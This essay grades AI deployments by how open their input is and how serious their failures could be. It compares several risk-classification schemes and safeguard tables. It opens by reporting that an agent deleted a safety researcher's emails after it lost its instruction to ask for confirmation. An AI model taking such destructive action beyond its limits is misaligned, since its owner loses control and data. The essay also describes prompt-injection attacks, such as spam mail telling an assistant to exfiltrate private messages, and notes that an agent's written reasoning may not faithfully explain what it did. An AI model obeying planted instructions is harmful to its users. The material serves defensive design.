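Weeks of use without trouble don't show how much harm an agent could do. Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, tried an agent on a test inbox for weeks without problems. On her real inbox, it lost the instruction to ask for confirmation and started deleting emails, and she had to run to the computer to stop it. *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the entire inbox was gone, while *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (OECD, 2026) puts the loss at hundreds of emails.

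### When the model only advises

The chatbot in (b) can only answer, so any harm depends on what a reader does next. Kennesaw State University suggests assessing how likely the reader is to act on an answer, how risky that action is, and how much confidence the answer deserves. If the assessor assumes the answer is wrong, as medical device manufacturers assume failure when they choose a class, only the first two factors matter.

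Grading a chatbot by what its text could lead to would give nearly every chatbot that accepts free text the same grade, because somebody can ask any of them a medical question. The consequence axis would then add nothing to the openness axis. Even the shop's chatbot would be high-consequence, since the customer with numb toes might read that tight shoes are to blame, put off seeing a doctor about diabetes, and eventually lose a foot.

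Another rule is to grade a system by what it can do itself. The shop's chatbot can only display text, so it gets a low grade. The grade is easy to check because the assessor only needs the system's list of tools. Unfortunately, a clinic's chatbot that tells patients whether their chest pain needs an ambulance would get a low grade too.

I would be wary of either rule on its own. A better rule is to grade advice by the decisions the deployer invites people to base on it and any others they regularly base on it.

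| Use | What the text could lead to | What the system can do | Decisions people base on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shop chatbot, asked about numb toes | High | Low | Low |
| Clinic chatbot, asked about numb toes | High | Low | High |

The shop still has to deal with an occasional medical question, but the openness axis already covers requests nobody planned for. If the shop finds in its logs that customers often ask about their health and follow the answers, the use has changed and needs a new grade.

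A notice that answers are "for information only" shouldn't lower the grade by itself. As with the "informs" column of the IMDRF matrix, readers may not use the answers in the way the official role describes. They are more likely to rely on an answer if they are in a hurry, have nobody else to ask or don't know enough to spot a mistake.

### Advice, review and direct commands in buildings

Research on building controls shows how the step from advice to action looks in one industry. Neubauer, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for HVAC Operations in Building Energy Systems*, reviewed 66 studies of language models for heating, ventilation and air conditioning. They distinguish four levels of responsibility:

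1. The model makes a recommendation, and an operator decides and acts.
2. The model produces something, such as code or a report, and a person reviews it before use.
3. The model gives direct commands where little is at stake, such as changing an office's temperature setting.
4. The model gives direct commands that affect safety, such as shutting down a boiler in an emergency, without human oversight.

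None of the studies had a model acting at level 4, and only four reached level 3. Neubauer and colleagues attribute this to researchers' restraint, which they consider justified. But we can infer little from this about how safe the lower levels are in daily use, because only four of the 66 studies had even pilot-level evidence and none reported sustained operation.

The levels mainly describe who decides, so they don't quite measure consequence. Advice about a thermostat and about an overheating boiler both belong at level 1, but an operator who follows bad advice about the boiler could get hurt. The review also describes mistakes that a person might easily miss. In one study, a model labelled equipment faults almost perfectly, but its reasoning about their causes was wrong, which could lead a technician to replace the wrong part. At level 2, a computer model of a building's energy use may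 run without errors but have the wrong floor area, and an owner could spend a lot on new equipment before anyone noticed.

### One fault, many people

The number of people affected depends partly on how many answers a system gives. Suppose 1 in 100,000 answers contains a dangerous error, and a service gives a million answers a day. Then

1,000,000 × 1/100,000 = 10 dangerous errors a day,

or 3,650 a year. At the same rate, the shop with 10,000 messages a month would have one about every ten months.

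The errors may not be independent, either. Copies of a model share the same faults, whereas a thousand pharmacists make different mistakes, some of which a colleague may catch. If the model gives the wrong dose for a drug, it will probably give it to most people who ask in similar words. If ten people a day receive that dose and nobody notices for 30 days, 300 people will have received it. Stein makes the related point that an alignment failure in a widely used model spreads to every agent built on it.

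A deployer such as a clinic can't see this total, because it knows only about its own patients. The model's developer, or a regulator that collects reports from many clinics, might be able to add up the cases. Scale shouldn't raise every grade automatically, since ten wasted trips to a shoe shop each day don't add up to a serious injury.

### Harms that don't fit on one scale

Giving consequence a single grade requires a way to compare a broken leg, a leaked medical file and being unlawfully refused a flat. Existing scores show how awkward this is. Stein rated the stakes of agents' tools using a survey that asks American workers how their decisions affect other people or their employer's image, reputation or finances. Each answer is one number, so harm to a patient and embarrassment to a company count on the same scale. On Anthropic's ten-point risk scale, moving containers of metallic sodium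 and other reactive chemicals in a laboratory averaged 4.8, and retrieving patients' medical records averaged 4.4. Anthropic treats the scores as rough comparisons, but it is unclear what even a rough comparison between those two would mean.

The harms also differ in when and how they become visible. An injury usually has an identifiable victim and a date. A data leak may cause no harm for years and then help a criminal impersonate someone, and no one can take the data back. A violation of rights may be invisible in any single case. Suppose the repair tool in (a) regularly ranked one building last, and most of its tenants belonged to the same ethnic group. The tool's low grade would be wrong, but each tenant would notice only a slow repair, and the landlord would have to compare waiting times across buildings to discover the discrimination.

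An assessor can rate safety, rights and data separately, use the highest rating as the grade, and keep all three on record. For (c), the safety rating is high because the wrong drug can kill, while the data rating might be medium because the questionnaire could leak. The company needs a medical check for the safety risk and access controls for the data risk.

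## How can the two axes be combined into a class?

The prescription tool in (c) has low input openness and high consequence, and the shop's chatbot in (b) has the reverse. To give each a single class, a deployer needs a rule for combining the two grades. Several groups have published rules for combining properties of AI systems, mostly for agents, but they disagree about which properties to use.

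### Meta's Rule of Two

The simplest is Meta's Rule of Two, from October 2025. It concerns three things an agent may be able to do:

- process untrusted input;
- access sensitive systems or private data;
- change things or communicate with the outside world.

An agent may do any two of these in one session, a stretch of work that begins with nothing in the model's memory. If a task needs all three, a person must approve the agent's actions, or the developer must supply another reliable check.

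The worst attacks need all three properties. Suppose a spam email contains instructions for the assistant in (d) to collect private messages and send them to the attacker. The attack fails if the assistant never reads strangers' mail, has no access to private messages, or can write only to trusted recipients. An agent can also switch from one pair of properties to another partway through a job. For example, it could research a subject on the open web, then permanently give up outside communication before it opens the company's files.

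| Use | Untrusted input | Sensitive access | Can change or send things | May run unsupervised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Repair tool | No | Tenants' details | Yes | Yes |
| (b) Shop chatbot | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| (c) Prescription tool | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| (d) Email assistant | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

The rule gives a sensible answer for (d), but it would let (c), the prescription tool, run unsupervised, although a bad renewal could kill someone. The rule addresses prompt injection, and Meta warns that following it doesn't protect against an agent's own mistakes. A deployer needs something else to guard against those in the prescription tool.

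Meta's rule builds partly on the "lethal trifecta", an earlier warning by the programmer Simon Willison that covered only the theft of private data. Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, welcomed the broader rule but objected to its diagram, which labelled the combination of untrusted input and the power to change things as "safe". That combination can do harm even without sensitive access. For instance, an agent that answers comments on a shop's public social media page may hold no private data, but a stranger might get it to announce a false product recall.

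Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that "sensitive" covers any system that matters for the user's security. An agent without sensitive access would therefore be working somewhere like a sealed test environment. Meta also changed the label to "lower risk". Ayzenberg's reading closes the gap, but it requires developers to decide which systems matter, which is most of what grading consequence involves, before they can apply the rule.

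### Schemes that use autonomy

Most other schemes include *autonomy*, which is how far a system acts without a person deciding or approving each step. One such scheme, the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), lists factors that raise either the impact or the likelihood of a failure.

| Raises the impact | Raises the likelihood |
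|---|---|
| Work with little tolerance for error | More autonomy |
| Access to sensitive data | More complex tasks |
| Access to external systems | Access to external systems |
| Wide powers to change things | An agent supplied or run by another company |
| Actions that are hard to reverse | A complex system, such as several agents working together |

The impact column is close to the consequence axis. Access to external systems appears in both columns because an agent that can reach the web may leak data to it and may also read hostile text there. A deployer who enables web access therefore has to reconsider both grades. IMDA gives no formula for combining the factors, but one of its examples is the software company Dayos, which sorts IT requests by severity, reversibility and whether a person could realistically review each step.

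Otten, Reis and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI in Systems Engineering*, use a table much like the one this section is heading for, but with autonomy in place of openness. Their scheme is for engineers who use language models at work. It has four levels of autonomy:

- 0: the model helps with material the user supplies.
- 1: the model makes suggestions, and the user approves each one.
- 2: the model works by itself while a person monitors it.
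- 3: nobody checks the output before it takes effect.

Combining the autonomy level with low, medium or high impact gives one of four levels of risk. A tool that suggests clearer wording for engineering requirements has autonomy 1 and medium impact, so it is low risk. A tool that tells people without legal training whether a law applies to them has autonomy 3 and high impact, so it is high risk. It only produces text, but its users can't tell whether the answer is right.

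Otten and colleagues relate impact and autonomy to two factors in the car standard, severity and controllability respectively. They treat exposure as how often and how widely people use the model. None of these depends on who writes the input, so the email assistant in (d) would get the same rating whether it read strangers' mail or only its owner's notes.

Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026), in *Recursive Governance*, propose a numerical score for agents in banks. (This is a different Narayanan from the co-author of the AI Snake Oil essay.) The score is

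0.6 × (impact × autonomy) + 0.4 × tools.

Impact runs from 1 to 10 and autonomy from 1 to 5. Each tool adds between 0.5 (for reading internal data) and 5 (for an irreversible action such as a wire transfer), and all the tools together can add at most 20. The cap is a good idea because it stops a long list of harmless search tools from moving an agent out of the lowest tier by itself.

The multiplication causes trouble, though. Take an agent with the highest possible impact and tool scores whose every action needs a person's approval, so that autonomy is 1. Its score is

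0.6 × (10 × 1) + 0.4 × 20 = 14.0,

which is below the 15.2 needed to leave the lowest tier. Agents in that tier need only a check on the distribution of their outputs before launch, whereas the top tier requires tests for prompt injection. A bank could therefore rely entirely on the person who approves the transfers, without ever testing how easily a stranger could steer the agent. The paper's own benchmark for an impact of 10 is an agent that acts without human confirmation, so an assessor might even count the approval twice, once under autonomy and again by lowering the impact.

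Toh and Jain (2026) use four axes in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*: capability, autonomy, the consequences of failure in the system's field, and its declared purpose together with its safety record. The axis with the highest rating sets the tier. Their tiers mainly determine who may obtain a system and on what terms, so they are less useful for choosing safeguards in a shop or a clinic.

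| Scheme | Includes openness | Includes autonomy | How it combines them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Yes | As a remedy | At most two of three properties |
| IMDA | Yes, under likelihood | Yes, under likelihood | Left to the organisation |
| Otten and colleagues | No | Yes | A table |
| Narayanan and Nagaraj | No | Yes | A weighted score |
| Toh and Jain | No | Yes | The highest of four axes |

### Should autonomy replace input openness?

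Autonomy could reasonably replace openness as an axis. If the assistant in (d) needs approval for every email, an attacker who takes it over still has to get a bad message past its owner. Autonomy is also easy to check, because anyone can see whether the software waits for a person's approval.

But a system's autonomy doesn't determine who can attack it. Suppose two assistants both send mail without approval. One reads the whole inbox, and the other reads only a calendar that its owner fills in. They have the same autonomy and could do the same damage, but a stranger can send input only to the first. The landlord's repair tool in (a) is also highly autonomous if it reorders the queue without asking anyone, yet no stranger can write any of its input.

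Autonomy could instead be a third axis. Three grades on each axis would give 27 combinations, which is awkward but possible. A more serious problem is that deployers often reduce autonomy as a safeguard, which can make the reasoning circular. If the owner of (d) adds an approval step, the autonomy grade drops and so does the class. If the lower class doesn't require approval, the owner can remove the step, and the class goes back up. Analysts applying ISO 26262 to cars avoid this by ignoring a system's built-in safety mechanisms when they choose its level.

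Under the two-axis scheme, an assessor likewise grades the email assistant as if it acts alone with every permission it has, and treats the owner's approval as one of the safeguards.

A class based only on these two axes loses some information about autonomy. IMDA points out that an agent told to use its best judgement is less predictable than one that follows a fixed procedure, even if nobody approves the steps of either. The openness grade captures part of this difference through the range of tasks. A deployer should record the level of autonomy alongside the class to capture the rest.

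### When one high score is enough

Adding more axes has another cost, which is clearest in a scheme with twelve. Liu, Saxena and Asthana (2026), in *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*, score an agent from 1 to 3 on dimensions such as autonomy, data sensitivity, reversibility and "blast radius", meaning how far harm could spread. None of the twelve is about who writes the agent's input. The main rules are:

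- Tier 1 (low risk): every dimension scores 1, and the average is below 1.5.
- Tier 2 (medium risk): the highest score is 2, or the average is at least 1.5.
- Tier 3 (high risk): any dimension scores 3, or the agent is fully autonomous.

In Liu and colleagues' scheme, an agent's tier is the highest of its twelve dimension scores, apart from a separate adjustment for autonomy. They say the average score also helps to separate Tier 1 from Tier 2, but it never changes the tier. An average of 1.5 requires at least one score of 2 or 3, which already rules out Tier 1.

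With that many dimensions, a high score somewhere is hard to avoid. If each dimension had an independent 20% chance of scoring 3, the share of agents in the top tier would be

1 − 0.8^12 ≈ 93%.

In practice, an agent that scores high on one dimension tends to score high on others. Liu and colleagues scored seven typical kinds of agent, and 11 of the 84 scores (13%) were 3s. If these had been spread at random, about 81% of agents would be in Tier 3. Only four of the seven were, because two agents had four 3s each. The other three were in Tier 2 (medium), even a tool that only suggests the next few words of code to a programmer.

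The result would be worse for the shop's chatbot in (b), which only tells people when the shop opens. The scoring guide assigns a 3 for blast radius to anything "public-facing", so the chatbot would share the top tier with the email assistant. Safeguards for that tier include outside validation and reports to a regulator, and the company's board might have to approve the launch.

Liu and colleagues anticipate the complaint that their rule is too strict, and reply that no number of low-risk properties should offset a high-risk one and that an early warning gives developers time to build protections. They are right to reject averaging, because forgetting each conversation doesn't make an agent safer if it can pay out any sum of money. But if most agents are in the top tier, a safety team can't use the tier to decide which one to examine first. The federal rule in FIPS 199 also takes the highest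 rating, but from only three kinds of loss, so the same 20% chance of a high rating on each would put 49% of systems in the top tier.

### The illustrative table

The two-axis scheme has four classes, with class 4 the most demanding. The table is illustrative, and nobody has derived it from accident data.

| | Low openness | Medium openness | High openness |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Low consequence** | 1 | 1 | 2 |
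| **Medium consequence** | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| **High consequence** | 3 | 3 | 4 |

In effect, consequence sets the class at 1, 2 or 3, and high openness adds one. Consequence counts for more because severe harm can occur without an attacker. For example, a model's mistake can leave a patient on a dangerous drug even if the patient answered every question honestly. By contrast, an attacker who takes full control of a chatbot that can only talk about shoes can do little harm with it.

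Low and medium openness always give the same class. This simplification is deliberate, because risk increases most when strangers can write the input. If the users are known and have one task, the deployer can look at a sample of what they type, trace an attack to an account and close that account. But the simplification understates the risk from insiders, since a dishonest employee with a free-text box might be as dangerous as a stranger.

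The four examples come out as follows.

| Use | Openness | Consequence | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Repair tool | Low | Medium | 2 |
| (b) Shop chatbot | High | Low | 2 |
| (c) Prescription tool | Low | High | 3 |
| (d) Email assistant | High | High | 4 |

The previous section gave the repair tool a low grade because one late repair does little harm. The grade here is medium because the tool could also discriminate by repeatedly ranking one building last, as that section described. This would be hard to undo, since the landlord would have to find and compensate everyone who had waited too long.

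### Keeping the two grades beside the class

The repair tool and the chatbot are both in class 2, but for nearly opposite reasons, so they need different safeguards. The repair tool only takes input from menus, so the landlord can test every possible request. The landlord should also compare waiting times across buildings. The shop should check its chatbot logs for prompt injections and questions it didn't plan for, and make sure that nobody connects the chatbot to customer accounts.

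A use can also change without changing class. Adding a free-text box to the questionnaire in (c) would raise openness from low to medium, but the tool would stay in class 3. A company that recorded only "class 3" would have no reason to revisit its tests.

The deployer should therefore write down both grades with the class, for example "class 2 (openness low, consequence medium)". IEC 62443 keeps a vector of seven ratings for a similar reason, and two grades are much easier to remember than seven. The class is still useful to someone who has to sort 50 uses in an afternoon, or to a manager deciding who must approve a launch.

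### Cox's criticism of risk matrices

The table looks like a *risk matrix*, a grid that rates each combination of a harm's likelihood and severity. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, argued that a typical risk matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, and that it may give the larger of two risks the lower rating.

Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, repeats one of Cox's examples, which uses a matrix from an American military standard. One machine leaks an ounce of fuel five times an hour. Another leaks 10 pounds once a week. Both leaks arguably happen often enough to get the highest rating for frequency, so only the size of a single leak separates them. The ounce counts as negligible and the machine gets a medium rating, while the 10-pound leak gets a high one. But the first machine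 loses

1 ounce × 5 × 24 × 7 = 840 ounces = 52.5 pounds a week,

which is more than five times as much as the second.

A matrix can do worse than random guessing if severe harms tend to be rare and mild ones common. Suppose severity and frequency are both scored from 0 to 1, scores above 0.5 count as high, and frequency always equals 0.75 minus severity. A harm with severity 0.4 then has frequency 0.35 and an expected loss of 0.4 × 0.35 = 0.14. Both scores are low, so it goes in the lowest category. A harm with severity 0.6 has frequency 0.15 and an expected loss of only 0.09, but the matrix ranks it above the first because its severity is high. Under these assumptions, the matrix gets every comparison between the two categories wrong, while random guessing would get about half of them right.

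The language model uses with the worst consequences may often have the most restricted inputs. For example, a company that renews prescriptions has good reason to use a fixed questionnaire, while a shop that answers questions about shoes can let people type what they like.

*Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?* (Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu, 2015) tested how much this matters with Canadian data on 12 infections that patients can catch from donated blood. The more severe infections were much rarer (correlation −0.81), but the matrix still put the real infections in a sensible order. The error Cox described appeared only when the researchers added invented infections that fitted the trend in the data. However, the matrix's lowest category included risks that differed by a factor of 1,000.

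Vatanpour and colleagues recommend continuing to use risk matrices to inform decisions, but not to drive them. This is moderately reassuring, but they tested only one set of hazards, and the severity figures in their "true" risks were judgements rounded to powers of ten. JPT, a petroleum industry magazine, reports on a review of matrices in oil and gas that also found some flaws correctable and others harder to correct.

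Krisper prefers numerical risk estimates to matrices, with a range for each quantity to show the uncertainty. This is clearly better for fuel leaks. For the email assistant, a realistic range for successful attacks might run from once in ten years to several times a day, depending on who targets the owner. The estimated losses would span an equally wide range, and the owner would still have to decide what protection to buy.

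Krisper's objection to arithmetic on ratings is harder to avoid. A rating of 4 is higher than a 2 but not necessarily twice as large, so multiplying ratings has no clear meaning. In Narayanan and Nagaraj's scheme, an agent with impact 4 and autonomy 5 gets the same score as one with impact 10 and autonomy 2, though there is no obvious reason why they should be equally risky. The two-axis table can also be written as a sum, but the sum is only a way to remember nine separate judgements, and anyone who disagrees with one cell can change that cell.

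Cox also proved which 3×3 matrices are consistent with expected loss. *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (Eight to Late, 2009) explains that, under three modest assumptions, every cell with the lowest likelihood or the lowest severity must be in the lowest category. Any cell in the low-likelihood column includes harms that almost never happen, whose expected loss is close to zero however severe they are.

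The two-axis table breaks this rule because its low-openness column contains classes 1, 2 and 3. This isn't a mistake, since low openness doesn't mean low likelihood. The prescription tool, for example, uses a fixed questionnaire but can still make bad decisions regularly.

A tool in a higher class can therefore have a lower expected loss. Suppose the shop's chatbot causes 500 wasted trips a month at $20 each, or $10,000. A class 3 tool that causes one loss of $120,000 every ten years costs $1,000 a month on average. Someone who wants to reduce total losses should fix the chatbot first, even though it is in a lower class. People should still demand stronger evidence and protection before they rely on the class 3 tool, because the loss from a single failure is too large to accept as a way of finding its faults.

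### Would two assessors choose the same class?

A class is of little use if it depends on who assigns it. Cox warned that different people can give opposite ratings to the same risk. Vatanpour and colleagues quote an ISO standard on risk assessment that describes the use of matrices as very subjective, with "significant variation between raters".

Ratings can be ambiguous even when their definitions look precise. Krisper points out that the car standard's exposure ratings distinguish situations that occur "a few times per year" from those that occur "once a month or more often", with no clear boundary between them. An analyst can also choose whether to count how often a situation occurs or measure how long it lasts, which may change the rating completely. Krisper estimates that moving a borderline case from level D to level C halves the development effort.

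The newer schemes for AI have the same problem. Liu and colleagues concede that their scoring is subjective, and their examples show it. They gave a 1 for blast radius to a group that includes customer-facing question-and-answer agents, though their guide gives public-facing agents a 3. They also gave a 1 for authority to act, the score for read-only or advisory systems, to agents that carry out purchases and payments. The guide gives full authority to execute transactions a 3, which would have moved those agents to the top tier.

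Few studies have measured agreement directly, and Waghmare and Sufi's two sets of labels for agents' tools matched only about half the time. Nobody has used the two-axis scheme, so its rate of agreement is unknown. It might be low, judging by the example of the repair tool. An assessor who thinks only of one late repair would choose low consequence and class 1. One who thinks of the neglected building would choose medium consequence and class 2. A third might see the neglect as discrimination and count it as a loss of rights, which is high consequence and class 3.

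Having few axes should help assessors agree a little more often. If two assessors had an independent 80% chance of agreeing on each axis or dimension, they would agree on both axes 64% of the time, but on all twelve of ARC's dimensions only 7% of the time. Assessors who give different grades could still reach the same class or tier, which is another reason to compare the grades.

Reading a finished matrix is also difficult. *The Risk Matrix*, a leaflet from Cambridge University's Winton Centre, which studies how people communicate risk, describes a study in which members of the public used a matrix to decide which of two risks was worse. Even with an improved design, they got only 11 of 18 questions right.

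An organisation could run a small test of the scheme before relying on it by giving several people the same written descriptions of 20 uses, having them grade each one separately, and comparing the results. When two assessors disagree, they should each name the harm they had in mind and who could cause it. For the repair tool, that conversation would probably take five minutes, and the landlord might learn that nobody has ever compared waiting times between buildings.

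## Which safeguards should each class require, and can a safeguard lower the class?

A deployer should choose safeguards based on which axis put the use in its class. The repair tool in (a) and the shop's chatbot in (b) are both in class 2, but abuse monitoring would not help the repair tool, and an undo function would not help the chatbot.

### Safeguards for open input

When strangers can write what a model reads, the right defence depends on how their text reaches the model. Natanzi and Tang list defences against attacks typed into a chat window, including rate limits, output filters and abuse monitoring. For attacks planted in outside content, they list approved sources, isolation of the text, filtering of what the system retrieves, and fewer permissions.

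The shop in (b) mostly needs rate limits and monitoring. If each visitor can send only 20 messages an hour, an attacker needs longer to find wording that works, and the shop has more time to notice. A per-sender limit does little to protect the email assistant in (d), because a criminal can send one email from each of a thousand addresses. The owner of (d) needs to isolate strangers' text, as in the design with separate planning and reading models.

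People can also screen the input. IMDA describes a company, Stability Solutions, whose employees vet outsiders' messages before its public-facing agent receives them. This might work for a demonstration agent with a few visitors a day, but it would defeat the purpose of a busy shop's chatbot, since an employee who has read the question could usually answer it.

### Safeguards for serious consequences

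If a model's mistakes could do serious harm, the deployer has to limit their effects. The usual starting point is *least privilege*, which means giving an agent only the data and tools its task requires. Applying it requires first knowing what the agent can do. Nannini, Smith and colleagues argue in *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) that a provider's basic task is to list the agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and affected people.

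Some powers are necessary but still need a limit. One of IMDA's examples is a payroll agent at Terminal 3, a data privacy company. Before each monthly run, the human resources director sets which employee records the agent may use and the most it may transfer in total. Separate hardware blocks anything outside those limits. The agent also never receives salary figures or bank details, so a prompt injection can't extract them from it. The agent could still make a mistake within the limits, but the company knows the most it can lose in a month.

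The other main safeguards for consequence are a way to undo changes, approval before irreversible steps, and an independent check on the result.

### A table of safeguards

The table lists illustrative safeguards for the two-axis scheme, whose classes are also illustrative. Each class requires the safeguards in its own row as well as those above it in the same column. A deployer skips any column that does not apply.

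| Class | Every use | If openness is high | If consequence is medium or high |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A named person in charge, a log, an off switch | Does not arise | Does not arise |
| 2 | Regular checks on a sample of outputs | Rate limits, abuse monitoring, a fixed reply to off-topic requests | Least privilege, a way to undo changes, a route for complaints |
| 3 | A staged launch | Isolation of strangers' text | Limits on amounts or doses, an independent check on serious decisions |
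| 4 | Review by someone outside the team | Tests by attackers who adapt | Approval before every irreversible step, enforced outside the model |

For the four examples, this might mean the following.

| Use | Class | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Repair tool | 2 (openness low, consequence medium) | It can reorder requests but not close them. Any request older than ten days goes to the top. The landlord compares waiting times between buildings every month. |
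| (b) Shop chatbot | 2 (openness high, consequence low) | Each visitor has a message limit. Medical questions get a fixed reply. Someone reads the oddest conversations every week. |
| (c) Prescription tool | 3 (openness low, consequence high) | It cannot change a dose or add a drug to its list. Separate software checks for interactions using the pharmacy's records. A doctor reassesses the patient after a set number of renewals. |
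| (d) Email assistant | 4 (openness high, consequence high) | A model without tools reads strangers' mail. The owner approves attachments and any message to a new address. Other mail waits ten minutes before it goes. |

The ten-day rule in (a) probably gives the most protection for the least effort of any safeguard in the table. It takes a few lines of ordinary code, and it stops a bad ranking, whatever the cause, from leaving a building at the bottom of the queue indefinitely.

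The reassessment in (c) responds to the Utah Medical Licensing Board's complaint that patients could keep refilling an outdated treatment. A deployer could also copy other restrictions from real pilot programs. PYMNTS's *Legion Health AI Cleared to Provide Faster Refills for Utah Patients* describes a psychiatric renewal system that accepts only stable patients who already have a treatment plan and have not been in a psychiatric hospital in the past year. The system cannot renew antipsychotics or controlled drugs, and it passes the patient to a human clinician at any sign of suicidality, mania, severe side effects or pregnancy.

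### How Dayos divides its IT tickets

Dayos, a software company that IMDA uses as an example, makes such a division within its own business. Its agent reads every internal IT request, and the type of request determines what the agent may do.

| Share of tickets | Examples | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | Password resets, access requests, status questions | Resolves the ticket with the user, without an engineer |
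| 30% | Accounting updates, failed connections between systems | Diagnoses the fault and proposes a fix, which an engineer must approve |
| 10% | Live software releases, security changes, changes to permissions | Does not touch them |

A reviewer audits a selection of tickets from the automated 60% every two weeks. Dayos says errors in this group do no lasting damage because every action is reversible. The case study gives no error rates for any of the three groups.

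Dayos's example is useful because it grades each type of action separately instead of giving the whole agent one grade. An agent that can reset a password does not also need permission to release software. Blocking 10% of actions outright is also a simple safeguard, since no one has to supervise an action that the agent can't take.

The claim about reversibility is more doubtful. An engineer can reset a password again in a minute, but if the first reset let a criminal into an employee's account, no one can retrieve the files the criminal copied in the meantime. Pretending to be a locked-out employee is a familiar way to attack a help desk. An audit two weeks later would be too late to prevent the theft. Dayos presumably checks who is asking, though the case study doesn't describe this, and that check probably matters more than the audit.

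The auditor also relies partly on the agent's own account of how it classified the ticket and how confident it was, which is recorded for each automated action. IMDA warns in the same framework that a model's written reasoning may not faithfully explain what it did. An auditor should therefore also check whose password changed and who asked for the change.

### Utah's acne pilot

In October 2026, Utah began a pilot in which an AI system from Nolla Health issues new prescriptions for acne. The patient fills in a questionnaire and scans their face from five angles, and the app proposes a treatment. *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor* (Sunil, 2026) reports that the pilot covers only treatments applied to the skin for mild to moderate acne. Severe or complex cases go to a doctor.

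Limiting which drugs a system can prescribe removes much of the risk. Isotretinoin, a common tablet for severe acne, can cause serious birth defects. A system that can prescribe only creams and gels cannot prescribe isotretinoin, however badly it misreads a photograph.

The rest of the protection comes from doctors, and it loosens in stages. ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026) gives the company's plan:

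1. For the first 100 patients, two doctors independently review and approve every prescription before the patient gets it. This lasts at least four weeks.
2. For up to 500 patients, the system prescribes directly, and a doctor reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly. This lasts at least eight weeks.
3. After that, a doctor reviews a 10% sample each month, plus every case that involves a side effect or a referral to a human.

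To advance, the company needs 95% agreement with the doctors, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) binds the company to the safeguards in its proposal for the 12 months of the pilot and bars its terms of service from excluding liability for harm that the system's outputs cause.

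The three stages do quite different things. In stage 1, a doctor can stop a bad prescription. In stage 2, a doctor can only find it afterwards, perhaps after a week of use. In stage 3, any one bad prescription that causes no obvious side effect has a 10% chance of review. If there were ten of them in a month, the chance that a random sample included at least one would be

1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 65%.

Sampling is therefore a reasonable way to find common faults but not rare ones, which seems acceptable for acne cream.

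Utah's renewal pilots use similar stages with different numbers. Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, a law firm's summary, says doctors check the first 250 renewals in each drug class that Doctronic's system handles, and about 10% after that. Counting by drug class makes sense because 250 good renewals of blood pressure tablets are little evidence of how well the system handles antidepressants. Legion Health's psychiatric system needs more than 98% agreement on its first 250 renewals, and doctors review the next 1,000 after they are issued. That threshold allows at most four disagreements in 250, compared with five in 100 for acne.

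### How standards let a safeguard lower a class

None of these examples answers whether a good safeguard should change the class itself. Safety standards do allow this, under conditions.

IEC 62304 takes into account *external risk controls*, which are precautions outside the software. In the 2006 edition, only hardware could lower the class, and only by one step. The 2015 amendment also allows an independent software system or a healthcare procedure, such as a nurse checking a dose, to lower the class, and removes the one-step limit.

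However, software that carries out a risk control takes its own class from the harm it prevents. If a small program is the only safeguard that stops a faulty dose calculator from killing a patient, that program is in class C. The manufacturer has moved the demanding work from the calculator to the small program, which is worthwhile if the program is much simpler.

ISO 26262, the car standard, allows a similar move called *ASIL decomposition*. Engineers can split one safety requirement between two independent parts and develop each part to a lower level. For level D, the permitted splits are:

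- C and A;
- B and B;
- D and QM, where QM means ordinary quality management.

If QM counts as 0, A as 1 and so on up to D as 4, the levels in each split add up to the original level. For the steering motor that could turn the wheel by itself at motorway speed, one computer could calculate how hard the motor should push, while a separate one cuts the power if the push is implausible. Engineers might develop both computers to level B. Each must meet the original requirement by itself, so a monitor that catches most but not all dangerous pushes doesn't qualify.

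I know of no accident data showing that two level B parts are as safe as one level D part. Adding levels this way is a convention, and it is reliable only to the extent that the parts fail independently.

The split between D and QM is the most useful one for language models because it puts the whole safety requirement on the simple part. In (d), a rule on the mail server could block the assistant's messages from leaving the company, even if the model remained as unpredictable as before. The worst credible harm would then be a confidential document reaching the wrong colleague, which might reduce consequence from high to medium and the class from 4 to 3. The rule would need testing to the class 4 standard, but a programmer can write it in ten lines and test it thoroughly.

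The car standard's notation also solves a problem from the previous section, where an approval step lowered the class and the lower class no longer required the step. ISO 26262 keeps the original level in brackets, so a part developed to level B for a level D requirement is marked B(D). A deployer could likewise label the restricted assistant "class 3 (4)" and name the rule that justifies the lower class. If someone removes the rule, the assistant returns to class 4.

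### What makes a safeguard independent

Two safeguards are independent enough to earn a lower class if no single cause makes both fail, and if the failure of one cannot disable the other. A little arithmetic shows how much depends on this. Suppose a model and its check each fail once in 100 cases. The chance that both fail is

P(model fails) × P(check fails, given that the model failed).

If a model and the check on its output each fail in 1 of 100 cases, and they fail independently, both fail in 1/100 × 1/100, or 1 in 10,000 cases. If the check instead fails in half of the cases where the model does, both fail in 1/100 × 1/2, or 1 in 200 cases, which is 50 times as often.

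Programs written by different people don't necessarily fail independently. In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 versions of a program written separately and ran each on a million test cases. The versions failed together far more often than independent programs would have, partly because the same inputs were hard for everyone. ISO 26262 accordingly warns that two identical copies of a part are generally not enough to justify a lower level.

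Language models are worse in this respect because they learn from much of the same text. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Elliot Kim and colleagues compared the answers of hundreds of models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same answer 60% of the time. More accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies. If the email assistant and a second model both read a stranger's message, the same misleading sentence may fool both.

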